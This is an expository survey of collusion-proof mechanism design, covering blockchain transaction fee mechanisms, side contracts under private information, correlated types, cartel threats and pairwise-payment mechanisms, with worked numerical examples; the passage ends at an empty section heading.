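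Akbarpour and Li studied revenue-maximising auctions for bidders with independent private values. A sealed first-price auction is credible because the winner pays their own bid, but it gives bidders a reason to bid below their values. An open ascending auction with a suitable minimum price is both credible and truthful, since a seller who invents a rival bidder to push up the price risks losing the real buyer. No sealed auction in this class has both properties. In this model, the seller can deceive bidders but does not make deals with them.

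Blockchains allow the operator to do that too. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Users submit transactions, and a miner chooses which ones go into the next batch, or block. Space is limited, so users bid for it under rules called a transaction fee mechanism. The software calculates the payments from the bids in the block and may destroy, or "burn", part of the money instead of paying it to the miner.

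Unlike Akbarpour and Li's seller, the miner therefore can't misstate the price, but can leave out bids, add fake ones or collude with users. *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung and Shi, 2021) describes the two models as incomparable. It also points out that smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, make side contracts on a blockchain easy to enforce.

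Suppose a block has room for three bids, of which the top two go through and each pay the amount of the third. With bids of 10, 8 and 3, the miner earns 6. By adding a fake bid of 7.90, or paying the third bidder to raise his bid to that amount, the miner can earn 15.80. Researchers have therefore looked for a mechanism in which users do best by bidding honestly and the miner cannot gain either by cheating alone or by colluding with users.

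Ethereum, a large blockchain, comes close to meeting all three requirements. When blocks have spare room, its mechanism works much like a fixed price that the software burns in full, and Tim Roughgarden showed that such a rule meets all three. When demand exceeds the available space, the mechanism behaves more like a first-price auction, so users have a reason to bid less than the space is worth to them. *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024) counted 5,840 full blocks among 256,595 in early 2024, or about 2.3 per cent.

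Chung and Shi proved that when block space is limited, no mechanism can both ensure that users bid honestly and prevent a miner from colluding with even one user, except one that never accepts a transaction. This holds even if the mechanism makes random choices, and the proof does not require the miner to behave honestly when acting alone.

For mechanisms without randomness, they first show that the miner must earn nothing from fees. If honesty is a user's best strategy, an accepted user pays the lowest bid that would still have been accepted. Bidding more doesn't change his payment, so it must not change the miner's income either. Otherwise the two would choose whichever bid earned the miner the most. The miner's income also can't jump at the threshold for acceptance, because a user whose value is very close to the threshold could bid on the other side of it at almost no loss, and the miner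 could more than compensate him from the jump. The miner's income therefore doesn't depend on any user's bid, and since it is zero when everyone bids zero, it is always zero.

Suppose the mechanism accepts some bid of 5, and so many additional users arrive with values of 6 that they can't all fit in the block. The miner can pick one newcomer who would be left out, have him bid 5, and build the block as if the other newcomers did not exist. That user gets in for no more than 5 and gains at least 1. The miner, who earns nothing from fees either way, can share the gain through a side contract. This harms other users whose transactions would otherwise have gone through.

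Under Roughgarden's original, weaker standard for collusion, a mechanism fails only if the miner and all the users together can gain at the expense of the protocol, for instance by reducing the amount burned. Deals that hurt other users do not count. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, found that weakening the standard does not help when a block holds one transaction and the mechanism makes no random choices. To withstand collusion by the whole group, the mechanism must give the place to the highest bidder, provided the bid exceeds a fixed amount, which it burns. For users to bid honestly, the winner must pay the second-highest bid or the burned amount, whichever is higher. But the miner can then raise the payment by adding a fake bid. Making the payment depend only on the winner's bid would instead give users a reason to bid less than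 the place is worth to them. Chung and colleagues extended the result to blocks of any limited size and to mechanisms that make random choices.

| Result | Mechanisms covered | Requirements that cannot all hold |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and Shi | Any limited block size, with or without randomness | Users bid honestly; a miner and one user cannot gain together |
| Gafni and Yaish | One transaction per block, no randomness | Users bid honestly; the miner cannot gain alone; the miner and all users cannot gain at the protocol's expense |
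| Chung and colleagues | Any limited block size, with or without randomness, if the mechanism asks users for their true values | The same three as Gafni and Yaish |

The qualification about true values matters because Chung and colleagues constructed a mechanism, which they call contrived, that meets the three requirements in the last row without requiring users to bid their true values. It works because Roughgarden's standard lets users follow one bidding strategy when acting alone and another when testing for collusion. If the strategy must be the same in both cases, the impossibility holds for every mechanism.

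### Ways around the limits

One way around these limits is to restrict participants' possible types. Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer (2015), in *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*, assume that everyone's cost is one of two known numbers. Suppose a buyer needs a route through a network in which each link has a separate owner, whose cost is either 2 or 6. The buyer picks the route with the lowest reported cost, breaks ties in a fixed order and pays 4 to each owner on the route. A low-cost owner gains 2 from being chosen, while a high-cost owner loses 2, which the buyer can cover with a fixed payment to everyone. An owner who changes the route by lying about their cost therefore loses 2, and no other owner can gain more than 2 from the change, so no bribe between two owners can make both better off.

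This protection does not extend to groups of three. Suppose two routes have two links each, all four owners have low costs and the buyer breaks the tie in favour of the upper route. If one upper owner claims a cost of 6, the buyer switches to the lower route. The upper owner who lied loses 2, but the two lower owners gain 4 between them and can pay him 3. The other upper owner loses 2 and receives no payment. Mihalák and colleagues also show that no bribe-proof mechanism for this problem exists on slightly more general sets of types, such as those with three possible costs.

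Another approach makes manipulation costly. The impossibility results for blockchains assume that a fake or exaggerated bid costs nothing if the mechanism rejects it. But on some blockchains, a later block may accept the same bid and charge for it. Chung and Shi treat a fraction of the largest possible future charge as the expected penalty for cheating. They construct an auction that gives users and the miner reason to be honest and withstands a miner colluding with any chosen number of users. As the expected penalty shrinks toward zero, so does the number of transactions the auction accepts.

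A designer can also ignore deals that the colluders could not carry out. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-Compatible Collusion-Resistance via Posted Prices*, require the deal between miner and user to be in each party's interest. Even under this weaker standard, when there is a single bidder, the only truthful mechanisms that qualify are fixed prices that are not too high.

The designer may also have information about who is colluding. Hagen notes that researchers have made VCG mechanisms collusion-proof by asking participants to report their coalitions as well as their values. This approach assumes that each participant belongs to one fixed coalition.

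Kudva and colleagues instead use a machine-learning classifier to predict who is colluding. Their auction sells identical items to bidders who each want one. It calculates a single price from the lower bids of those the classifier labels honest and offers them the items first. Suspected colluders can buy whatever is left at the same price. Their bids don't affect the price or what the first group receives, and nobody in the first group can lower the price and still win. If the classifier makes no mistakes, bidding truthfully is therefore a dominant strategy for everyone, including the colluders acting as a single unit.

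If the classifier makes mistakes, honest bidders still have no reason to lie, but colluders may. Kudva and colleagues then guarantee a minimum expected value for all bidders together and for the honest bidders alone. These guarantees assume that all values come independently from one known distribution, that colluders follow a particular strategy, and that the classifier correctly identifies more honest bidders than there are items. The possible loss grows with the number of honest bidders misclassified as colluders, which makes these errors more harmful than missed colluders.

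Kudva and colleagues simulated auctions with 110 bidders and 10 items, varying the share of colluders from 10 to 90 per cent. They measured revenue, total value and the value going to honest bidders, each as a share of what a VCG auction without collusion would achieve. When a coin toss decided whom to suspect, the auction combining VCG with posted prices had a worst result on any measure of 80 per cent with one distribution of values and 57 per cent with another. The worst results were 49 and 39 per cent for VCG with collusion, and 24 and 38 per cent for posted prices. A coin toss gives no information about who is colluding, so the improvement must come from how the auction combines the two older designs.

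The guarantee that everyone will be honest depends on accurate information. It covers only a single group of colluders whose members are all known. If one of them secretly pays a bidder to bid less, and the classifier has cleared that bidder, the price can fall for every winner.

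## How private information obstructs side contracts

A rule that must resist every bribe has to resist bribes between people who know each other's types, but many colluders lack this knowledge. Two suppliers who plan to rig an auction may each have a reason to mislead the other about its own costs, just as they mislead the buyer. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort modeled this difficulty in articles published in 1997 and 2000 and found that a principal can sometimes use it to make collusion harmless.

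### A second mechanism behind the first

*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort 1998), a working paper for the second article, sets out the model that Che and Kim later adopted. After everyone has accepted the official mechanism, a third party that doesn't know anyone's type proposes a side contract. For every combination of types, the contract states what the participants will report to the principal and what they will pay each other. If all accept, they tell the third party their types and send the principal the reports it recommends. The principal makes the decision and the official payments, and then the participants make the side payments.

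The third party wants to maximise the members' total payoff, but it has to design its own mechanism and faces the same difficulties as the principal. The members must find it worthwhile to tell the third party the truth. Each member, whatever his type, must expect at least as much from the side contract as from the official mechanism alone. The side payments must also add up to zero, because the third party has no money to contribute.

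Laffont and Martimort use the third party as shorthand for the repeated dealings through which people learn to collude, so no actual person needs to fill the role. Because the third party's contracts are binding, the model describes the most a coalition could achieve.

Under the collusion-proofness principle, a principal loses nothing by ruling out mechanisms that allow collusion. If a mechanism produces some outcome after a side contract has changed the reports, the principal can get the same outcome from a mechanism that gives the participants no reason to change them. The argument resembles the proof of the revelation principle. Participants report their types to the new mechanism, which alters the reports as the third party would have done and adds the side payments to the official ones. If a further side contract could improve on this for the coalition, the third party could have offered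 both contracts as one from the start.

The principle guarantees that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. It also relies on passive beliefs, meaning that when someone refuses a side contract, the others learn nothing about his type. Laffont and Martimort do not let the principal ask about the side contract itself, because the third party could dictate those answers too, the principal could then ask about that, and the process might never end.

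### Selling the firm to the coalition

Hidden types alone don't stop collusion. In an example from Che and Kim, a buyer values a job at more than 2, and either of two suppliers can do it. Their costs are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder gets the job and is paid the higher bid. If both suppliers bid their true costs, the buyer pays the higher cost, which averages 2/3. If the suppliers don't collude, she cannot do better.

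But the suppliers can first hold a private auction, in which each offers the other a sum to stand aside. The one with the higher offer pays it, and the other bids 1 in the official auction, so the buyer pays 1. In equilibrium, a supplier whose cost is c offers (1 − c)/3. With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, the cheaper supplier pays the other about 0.23 and makes a profit of about 0.47, compared with 0.30 under honest bidding. Neither supplier has to know the other's cost, and the cheaper one still gets the job.

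Che and Kim keep the rule that the lower bidder does the job but change the payments. The buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, who acts as the main contractor and must pay the lower bidder its bid. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost c bids 1/2 + c/3. With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, the suppliers bid 0.6 and 0.7, so the lower bidder receives 0.6 and the higher bidder keeps about 0.07. Averaged over the rival's possible costs, each supplier earns as much as in a second-price auction with honest bids, so it has the same reason to take part.

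The suppliers together receive 2/3 whatever they bid, so their joint profit is 2/3 minus the cost of whoever does the job. This makes them the residual claimant, the party that keeps what is left after fixed payments to everyone else. Che and Kim call this "selling the firm" to the coalition. The suppliers' joint profit is highest when the cheaper one does the job, and the auction already gives the job to that supplier.

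The buyer could get the same result by paying 2/3 to a consortium of the two suppliers, run by someone who does not know their costs. Giving the contract to one supplier and letting him deal with the other can be worse, because he may distort the work to increase his own profit. Che and Kim conclude that, when types are independent, collusion does not make this kind of delegation easier to justify.

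### Why colluders run out of money

In the procurement example, the suppliers and the buyer want the same supplier to do the job. Often, however, the principal's best plan wastes something that the participants could share. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov, 2008) considers a seller with one item and two bidders, whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Without collusion, the seller earns most by selling to the bidder with the higher value if that value is above 1/2 and keeping the item otherwise. She loses some sales but can charge more for the others, and her revenue averages 5/12.

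She can sell the firm here too. Each bidder agrees to pay half of 5/12 whatever happens. The two then bid for the item, and any further payments go from one bidder to the other. In equilibrium, a bidder whose value is below 1/2 does not bid. If both values are below 1/2, neither gets the item, even though they have already paid for it. Their combined payoff would be higher if the bidder with the higher value always took it.

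To arrange this, the third party must find out which bidder has the higher value. A bidder with a high value could pay less by claiming a lower one, so the side contract must leave him enough surplus, called an information rent, to make honesty worthwhile. If the item always goes to the bidder with the higher value, the two bidders' rents total at least 1/3 on average, which is what two honest bidders would together earn in a second-price auction with no minimum price.

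| Who gets the item | Average value created | Left after paying the seller 5/12 | Rents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the higher-value bidder | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The higher-value bidder, if that value is above 1/2 | 7/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The first plan is 1/12 short, and the third party has no money to make up the difference. The seller's plan leaves exactly enough. Any plan that allocates the item differently from the seller's would also fall short, because at most 5/12 can remain after the bidders receive their rents. The principal creates this shortage on purpose. Che and Kim compare it with bargaining between a buyer and a seller who hide their values, where the same shortage prevents some worthwhile trades.

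For independent types, Che and Kim prove that a principal can obtain any average payoff V that she could have had without collusion. Their construction preserves the average payment each participant expects from each report, so everyone still has the same reasons to join and be honest. It then adjusts the individual payments so that their total always equals the decision's value to the principal minus V. The principal therefore keeps V whatever the participants report. She doesn't need to know who organises the collusion, whose interests it serves or whether the colluders trade items among themselves afterwards.

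Laffont and Martimort had reached the same conclusion in 1997 for a narrower case, with two participants who each have two possible types and whose contributions are useful only in fixed proportions. Their result requires a mechanism that can treat the two participants differently.

The fixed total protects the principal's payoff even if the colluders know each other's types, but the protection of the decision depends on their not knowing them. If the two bidders could see each other's values, they would owe each other no rents and could claim the item every time, though the seller would still get her 5/12. AI agents might remove this obstacle to side contracts if they could verify each other's private information.

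### When one participant's type is a clue to another's

Agents' types are often related. Two suppliers may buy the same materials, and an inspector's findings depend on the inspected firm's costs. Without collusion, this helps the principal because she can check one report against another.

Suppose a buyer needs one part from each of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is 4 or 7 with equal probability, and the two costs match four times in five. The buyer pays 4 to a supplier who reports 4. A supplier who reports 7 gets 8 if the other also reports 7, but only 3 if the other reports 4. A supplier whose cost is 7 receives 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7 on average. One whose cost is 4 would average only 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 by claiming 7, so he gains nothing from lying. The buyer gets both parts for 11 on average, which equals their average production cost, so the suppliers earn no information rents.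 Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved in 1988 that even a slight correlation between costs can be enough to eliminate these rents.

The scheme encourages collusion. If both suppliers always report 7, the buyer pays a total of 16, which is more than the 14 she would pay by offering each of them 7. Both suppliers profit whatever their costs, and neither has to tell the other anything. Weaker correlation between costs makes the problem worse, because the buyer needs larger rewards and penalties to discourage lying. If the costs matched only 55 per cent of the time, she would have to pay each supplier 20.50 when both reported 7, and charge 9.50 to a supplier who reported 7 alone.

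Laffont and Martimort studied two participants whose values for a public good are positively correlated. They found that preventing collusion leaves the principal worse off. She can no longer use extreme rewards and penalties, so she must leave rents to participants with high values, and she provides less of the public good to reduce those rents. When the correlation is weak, the constraints that collusion places on her take the same form as if the colluders could prove their types to each other.

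As the correlation disappears, the principal's loss from collusion, relative to the best outcome for independent types, also disappears. She then knows as much about each participant as the other participant does, so the colluders have no advantage over her. At the other extreme, when the values almost always match, the principal can break up the coalition by canceling the project whenever the reports differ. She loses very little because she rarely has to cancel, and she comes close to the outcome she could achieve if she knew everyone's values.

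Meng and Tian (2014), in *Collusion-Proof Mechanism Design in Two-Agent Nonlinear Pricing Environments*, found a similar loss for a seller who faces two buyers with correlated tastes. The loss can be larger if the buyers can resell to each other, and in that case it does not disappear as a positive correlation shrinks towards zero.

Two participants are a special case. To sell the firm when types are correlated, the principal must preserve what each participant of each type expects from each possible report, and also fix the total payment for every combination of reports. For two participants with two types each, Che and Kim count 12 such conditions but only 8 payments to set. Adding a third participant with three types gives 29 conditions and 36 payments. These counts are only suggestive, since some conditions may repeat others, but Che and Kim also prove that the method works for almost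 every pattern of correlation when there are at least three participants. If there are exactly three, one of them must have more than two possible types. The principal can then leave the participants no rents, even if they collude.

That result concerns collusion by all participants together. If only two of them collude, the problem that Laffont and Martimort found can return, and Che and Kim leave open whether a principal can prevent it and at what cost.

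### Groups that prey on other participants

Local construction firms that meet regularly may collude when they bid against a firm from elsewhere, and they can gain at that firm's expense as well as the buyer's. Che and Kim extend their method to this case, where only some participants collude, for independent types. The principal must be able to identify two participants who would belong to any coalition, but she doesn't need to know the other members. Those two bear all the risk of the payments to everyone else. The others must have terms under which, whatever the rest report, honesty is their best choice and joining never leads to a loss.

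Suppose three suppliers, two of them local, have independent costs between 0 and 1. A second-price auction with honest bids would cost the buyer 1/2 on average. Under the new design, the third supplier keeps the terms of that auction: if he bids lowest, he wins the job and receives the lower of the two local bids. But the buyer gives the two local firms a total of 1/2, and they must pay the third supplier out of it.

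If the third supplier's cost is 0.1 and the lower local cost is 0.4, he receives 0.4 when everyone is honest. If the local firms claim a cost of 0.2, he receives only 0.2 and they keep the difference. The buyer loses nothing, and the third supplier still covers his cost, but his profit falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

The local firms do not know the third supplier's cost in advance. Together they would do best by always bidding half of their lower cost, which would raise their average joint profit from 1/6 to 5/24. But they would then win more jobs, and a firm that wins more often gains more by exaggerating its cost to its partner. The rents needed to keep the two honest with each other would rise from 1/6 to 1/4, which exceeds the 5/24 they would earn. If they already knew each other's costs, they would need no rents and could bid this way. The design therefore guarantees the buyer's payoff and the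 third supplier's willingness to take part, but his profit depends on how little the colluders know about each other.

### Risk and shared knowledge

Selling the firm moves all the risk from the principal to the participants. In the auction with two suppliers, costs of 0.90 and 0.96 lead to bids of 0.80 and 0.82. The winner receives 0.80 for a job that costs him 0.90, and the loser receives 2/3 from the buyer but must pay out 0.80, so both lose money. Che and Kim assume that participants care only about their average profit. Suppliers who dislike risk would want compensation for it, and those short of cash might be unable to pay.

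The buyer also has to know how costs are distributed in order to set the price. Suppose she offers 2/3 but costs range from 0.5 to 1. The lower of the two costs averages 2/3, so the suppliers would make no joint profit on average, and one with a high cost would have good reason not to take part. The suppliers need to know the distribution too, because each bases his bid on what he expects from the other. In general, the method cannot make honesty a dominant strategy for everyone, and for that reason the limits on rules that must resist every bribe do not apply to it.

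### Colluding before joining

The model also assumes that participants accept the principal's mechanism before they collude, so the two suppliers have already committed to doing the job for 2/3. If they can compare costs before accepting, neither will participate when both costs are above 2/3, which happens one time in nine. The buyer then goes without a job that she values at more than 2.

Pavlov's seller has the same problem. Bidders who compare values first will refuse to pay the fixed fees when both values are below 5/12, which cuts her average revenue from 5/12 to about 0.34. She would do better with an ordinary second-price auction and a minimum price of 1/2, where colluders would pay only the minimum price but she would still earn 0.375 on average.

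Pavlov shows how the seller can recover the whole 5/12. A bidder who stays out now pays nothing. If only one bidder takes part, he gets the item for 5/9. If both take part, the higher bidder gets the item and pays his bid to the other, who pays 5/9 to the seller. In equilibrium, bidders take part only if their values are above 1/2. At least one does so with probability 3/4, so the seller's expected revenue is 3/4 × 5/9 = 5/12.

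The bidders now pay 5/9 between them if they get the item and nothing if they don't. Together they would do best by buying only when the higher value is above 5/9. But the third party cannot tell who has a low value, so it has to share part of the gain with bidders who would have earned nothing in the official auction, which leaves too little for bidders with higher values. A bidder whose value is 1 expects 0.375 from the official auction but only about 0.36 from the side contract if the two bidders share the surplus equally. Any bidder whose value is above about 0.53 would refuse the side contract.

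Che and Kim (2009), in *Optimal collusion-proof auctions*, prove that the seller can still earn as much as in the best auction without collusion if at least one bidder doesn't collude, if there are several separate cartels, or if that auction would sometimes leave the item unsold. In other cases she may have to accept less. An earlier version with the same title (2007) adds that in those cases her best auction under collusion sometimes withholds the item from all the colluding bidders.

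The procurement example meets none of these conditions if both suppliers collude, because the buyer's best plan without collusion is always to buy. Suppliers who coordinate their reports will choose whichever combination pays them most for the job, so the buyer pays the same total every time. To get the job done even when both costs are close to 1, she must offer 1, the same price as in the rigged auction.

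### Threats against those who refuse

Pavlov's design works because a bidder who refuses the side contract can go back to an honest auction. The results can change if the colluders can punish him for refusing, or if one of them writes the side contract for his own benefit.

In Quesada's (2004) *Collusion as an Informed Principal Problem*, one of two suppliers proposes the side contract to the other. They make inputs that are useful only together, and their costs are independent and either low or high. If they collude after accepting the principal's offer, the principal loses nothing, even if the proposer can threaten to report a high cost if his partner refuses. The threat can hurt a low-cost partner because the principal orders less when either supplier reports a high cost, which reduces that partner's rent. The principal can counter the threat by changing the proposer's payments, but the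 suppliers then make a combined loss when both have high costs.

If the suppliers collude before accepting the contract, they will refuse it whenever they would jointly lose money, so this remedy fails. Collusion then lowers the principal's payoff. Her best contract treats the suppliers differently and gives the proposer a higher expected profit than his partner. Quesada finds that, with the same timing and threats, collusion would not hurt the principal if a third party maximised the suppliers' total payoff. The loss arises because the proposer will sacrifice joint profit to increase his own share.

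A proposer might prefer not to carry out his threat once his partner has refused, since reporting a high cost can hurt him too. Quesada suggests that the proposer could leave a large deposit with a bank and, after a refusal, recover it only if he carries out the threat. If he does not, the deposit could be claimed by a witness, who receives a small fee for agreeing to the arrangement.

Dequiedt (2006), in *Efficient Collusion in Optimal Auctions*, shows how threats can remove the protection that private information gives a seller. In the model, two bidders each have one of two possible values, and a third party can coordinate their decisions to take part and enforce punishments. If the bidders can also pass the item to each other, the seller can earn no more than she would from a single buyer with the higher of their two values. Suppose each value is 6 or 10 with equal chances. Without collusion,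 the best auction earns 8 on average. Against this cartel, the seller's best option is in effect to charge 10. There is a 75% chance that at least one bidder is willing to pay that, so she earns 7.50 on average.

The seller wants to make refusing the cartel attractive, because the cartel would then have to pay its members more to join. But if one bidder refuses, the third party can tell the other bidder to stay out of the auction, so the refuser gets no more than a lone bidder would. The seller could offer a lone bidder generous terms, but the cartel would then send only one bidder to get those terms for itself. Dequiedt says this result differs from those of Pavlov and of Che and Kim because the model allows only two possible values and, more importantly, lets the cartel punish a refusal. In the other models, a refusal leads back to the honest auction.

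If bidders cannot enforce a collusive contract, a seller may be able to reward them for breaking it. *Collusion via Information Sharing* describes an auction in which breaking any collusive plan earns a bidder more than the plan's entire surplus. The auction also achieves the best possible revenue when the bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution. However, Che, Condorelli and Kim (2018) find in *Weak Cartels and Collusion-Proof Auctions* that auctions that maximise efficiency or revenue are often open to collusion even when bidders do not pay each other.

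## Guaranteeing each participant a payoff whatever the others do

Dequiedt's cartel holds together because a bidder who refuses to join expects a poor payoff. A mechanism can remove the threat of a poor payoff by giving every participant a strategy that guarantees him a set amount on average, even if all the others conspire against him. If these guarantees are large enough, a coalition gains nothing by colluding.

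### Why a coalition can keep only its own share

Endre Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, gives the example of three people deciding on a project. The project is worth either −6 or 10 to each person, with equal probability and independently of the others. It should go ahead if its total value is positive, which happens when at least two of them value it at 10. If all three report their values honestly, this rule produces an average total value of 9, or 3 per person.

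Suppose payments among the three guarantee each honest participant an average of 3, whatever the other two report. Suppose also that the payments balance, so no money enters or leaves the group. If two participants collude and the third is honest, the third still averages 3. The three together cannot average more than 9, because no way of deciding creates more value than that and the payments add none. The two colluders together can therefore average at most 6, which they would also get by being honest.

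Safronov (2018), in *Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation*, proves that the same subtraction works for a coalition of any size, even if its members know each other's types and act as a single player. Suppose one colluder values the project at −6 and the other at 10. The honest participant still averages 3, so the pair gets the project's average value minus 3 and does best by maximizing that value. With honest reports, the project goes ahead only if the third person values it at 10. Its value then averages 7 and the pair gets 4. If both colluders claim 10, the project always goes ahead, its average value falls to 6 and the pair gets 3.

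The coalition is the residual claimant, as in Che and Kim's construction, but the guarantees protect the honest participants as well as the principal. They also hold even if the colluders have no secrets from each other.

The argument fails if the payments do not balance. Csóka describes a variant of the Clarke–Groves rule that offers the same three guarantees but lets the organiser add or remove money. If all three participants share their information, they can raise their average total from 9 to 15 without changing any decision, and the organiser pays the difference.

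With balanced payments, the guarantees also rule out inefficient equilibria. No participant gets less than his guarantee in equilibrium, because he could report honestly instead. Since the guarantees already add up to the largest possible average total payoff, every equilibrium reaches that total.

### Payments between each pair

Safronov achieves this by making each pair of participants compensate each other for the effects of their reports. Everyone reports at the same time, and the organiser then processes the reports in an order announced beforehand. After each report, the organiser recalculates the payoff every participant can expect from the final decision. Anyone else whose expected payoff has risen pays the increase to the participant who made the report, who in turn pays the decrease to anyone whose expected payoff has fallen.

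In Safronov's example, a city can build one free park, either near residents 1 and 3, who are neighbours, or near resident 2. A nearby park is worth 8 or 20 to each resident with equal probability, and a distant one is worth nothing. Resident 2 should get the park only if he values it at 20 and both of the others value it at 8. The table shows the calculation when all three report 8.

| Report processed | Resident 1 expects | Resident 2 expects | Resident 3 expects | Payments |
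|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 13 | 2.5 | 13 | None |
| Resident 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 2 pays 2.5 to 1; 1 pays 1 to 3 |
| Resident 2 | 8 | 0 | 14 | 1 and 3 each pay 2 to 2 |
| Resident 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 | None |

Resident 2 does not get the park, but he receives 4 and pays 2.5, so he ends up with 1.5. If he had valued the park at 20 and said so, he would have got it and ended up with 3.5 after payments. The average of these two outcomes is 2.5, which is what he could expect at the start.

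An honest participant's expected payoff is the sum of what he expects from the decision and the payments he has made and received so far. When somebody else's report changes the first part, he pays or receives exactly that change, so the sum stays the same. His own report can change the first part and bring him payments, but both average zero over his possible types, because the earlier calculation already averaged over them. The guarantee therefore holds however the others coordinate, provided that they don't know his type when they report.

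Under the Clarke–Groves rule, residents 1 and 3 could secure the park by each claiming it was worth 20 to them when it was worth only 8. With pairwise payments, this lie reduces their joint average from 15.5 to 13.5.

Balanced payments alone do not guarantee each participant a payoff whatever the others do. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a mechanism that pays each participant for the average effect of his report on everyone else and charges the others in equal shares, whether or not the report affects them. Honesty is still each individual's best choice on average, but groups can exploit the equal shares. In the three-person project, a pair with values of −6 and 10 can both claim 10 and raise their joint average payoff from 2 to 5, while the honest participant's average payoff falls from 5 to 1. With only two participants this problem disappears, because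 each pays for the whole effect of the other's report on himself.

### Decisions over time

Liu (2018), in *Collusion-Proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, points out that participants have more opportunities to collude when they interact over time. People who run a project together for a year, for example, keep learning about their costs and report many times. Csóka, Liu and colleagues, in *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, extend the guarantees to such settings. Each pairwise payment now also covers the effect of a report on the other person's expected payoff in all later periods. Each participant can still guarantee himself an expected payoff by being truthful, and these guarantees add up to the highest total the group can expect at the outset. The results also hold if participants take private actions or observe each other's true past types.

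Susan Athey and Ilya Segal's balanced team mechanism (2013) extends the rule of equal shares to repeated reports. Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, shows how the mechanism can fail with three or more participants. In the example, Blue and Red will each value a project at either 1 or 4, and the project would cost Green 6, so it should go ahead only if both values are 4. In every round before the decision, Blue and Red each report how likely their own value is to be 4.

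If Blue lowers his reported probability, the project becomes less likely. If Red's value is high, Red would lose 4 without the project and Green would avoid a loss of 6, so the others would gain 2 on balance. The mechanism therefore pays Blue 2 times the reduction, multiplied by Red's last reported probability. If Blue and Red both report 1 in one round and 0 in the next, each earns 2. They can then go back to 1 at no cost, because each payment depends on the other's last report, which was 0. If Green is the only other participant, Blue and Red each pay half of the other's 2 and Green pays the rest, so Blue and Red each gain 1 per cycle and Green loses 2.

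Blue and Red don't need to agree on this, because once one of them starts, the other gains by joining in. In this example, honesty depends on each believing that the other's last report is the best available forecast. Csóka finds that even a tiny chance of slightly better information is enough to start the cycle.

The pairwise mechanism processes the reports within a round one by one and, in its symmetric version, averages over all possible orders. Raising a probability then costs Blue and Red as much as they earn by lowering it, so they gain nothing from the cycle. Athey and Segal's own trading example avoids the problem because it involves only two people, who learn their private information at different times, and in that case the two mechanisms coincide.

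### When the starting types are unknown

To calculate these payments, the organiser needs to know how likely each participant's possible values are. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) removes this requirement by treating the probabilities as a starting type that participants report before they learn their actual values.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo want the same item. Ada's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 14, Ben's anywhere between 5 and 11, and Cleo's is always 8. If the item goes to whoever values it most, its value to the winner averages 9 15/16. An organiser who knew the three ranges could guarantee the participants payoffs that add up to this whole amount.

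An organiser who does not know the ranges must promise each participant a payoff that holds whatever ranges the others claim. Csóka guarantees each participant the average payoff he or she would get if all three had his or her range and the item went to the person with the highest value, without payments. With a range from a to b, the highest of three values averages (a + 3b)/4, and each person's average payoff is a third of that. The guarantees are 3 2/3 for Ada, 3 1/6 for Ben and 2 2/3 for Cleo. They add up to 9 1/2, which leaves 7/16 for the organiser to distribute.

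Apart from any share of the 7/16, Cleo pays 5 1/3 if she gets the item and receives 2 2/3 if she doesn't, so she is guaranteed a payoff of 2 2/3. Ben's payoff varies. If Ada reports a value below 8, he gets 2 5/12 when his own value is below 8 and an average of 3 11/12 when it is above 8. Both cases are equally likely, so he averages 3 1/6.

Because the guarantees no longer use up the whole total, the argument against coalitions becomes weaker. Ada and Ben cannot reduce an honest Cleo's payoff below 2 2/3, but they may be able to capture some of the 7/16. The organiser may distribute that surplus according to the reported ranges, which can give people a reason to misreport them. Csóka says explicitly that the guarantees do not imply honest reporting. However, if the participants know each other's ranges, every equilibrium yields an average total of at least 9 1/2, or about 96 per cent of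 what is possible. The paper's title therefore uses "collusion-proof" in a weaker sense than usual, since collusion may still change the outcome.

Csóka also shows how to do without money when the same three people share an item over many rounds. The mechanism keeps accounts of virtual payments and excludes anyone who overdraws. This lowers the guarantees, and Ada's over T rounds becomes 3 2/3 × T − 10.26 × √T × ln T − 13.25. For 100 rounds this is below zero, so the guarantee is useless. It is about 2.72 per round over 10,000 rounds and 3.52 over a million. Csóka expects that better techniques could reduce the loss.

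The factor of 0.872 highlighted in the abstract applies to repeated allocation of a single item when each participant must receive it a prescribed share of the time. Csóka proves that no rule which respects these shares can give everyone more than 1.147 times the guaranteed level, so the guaranteed level is at least about 0.872 of the most that any such rule could give everyone. Without prescribed shares, the limit is 1.283 times and the factor is 0.779. These comparisons leave out the loss from not using money.

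The factor measures how much room there is to raise all the guarantees together. It does not mean that the participants get 87.2 per cent of the largest possible total. Suppose one participant always values the item at 100, the other always values it at 1, and each is due the item in half of the rounds. Their guaranteed levels are 50 and 0.50 per round, and no rule without payments can raise both. These guarantees add up to 50.50, whereas giving the item to the first participant every time would create 100. The factor also does not measure how often people would collude or how much they would gain.

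Competition offers another way to deal with unknown starting types. In the tendering mechanism that Csóka describes in the 2026 paper, candidates offer contracts that specify their pay in every eventuality. The principal chooses the offers and the plan that give her the highest guaranteed payoff, even if everyone she accepts conspires. If she needs only one contractor, a candidate can promise her a fixed sum and keep whatever else the project earns, and she accepts the highest promise. Bidders who collude secretly can do no better than an open consortium, because only their best offer matters. However, they can still form a consortium and weaken the competition. Csóka's earlier work proves full efficiency only under perfect competition, or when the candidates know each other's starting types and the principal doesn't.

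### What the guarantees depend on

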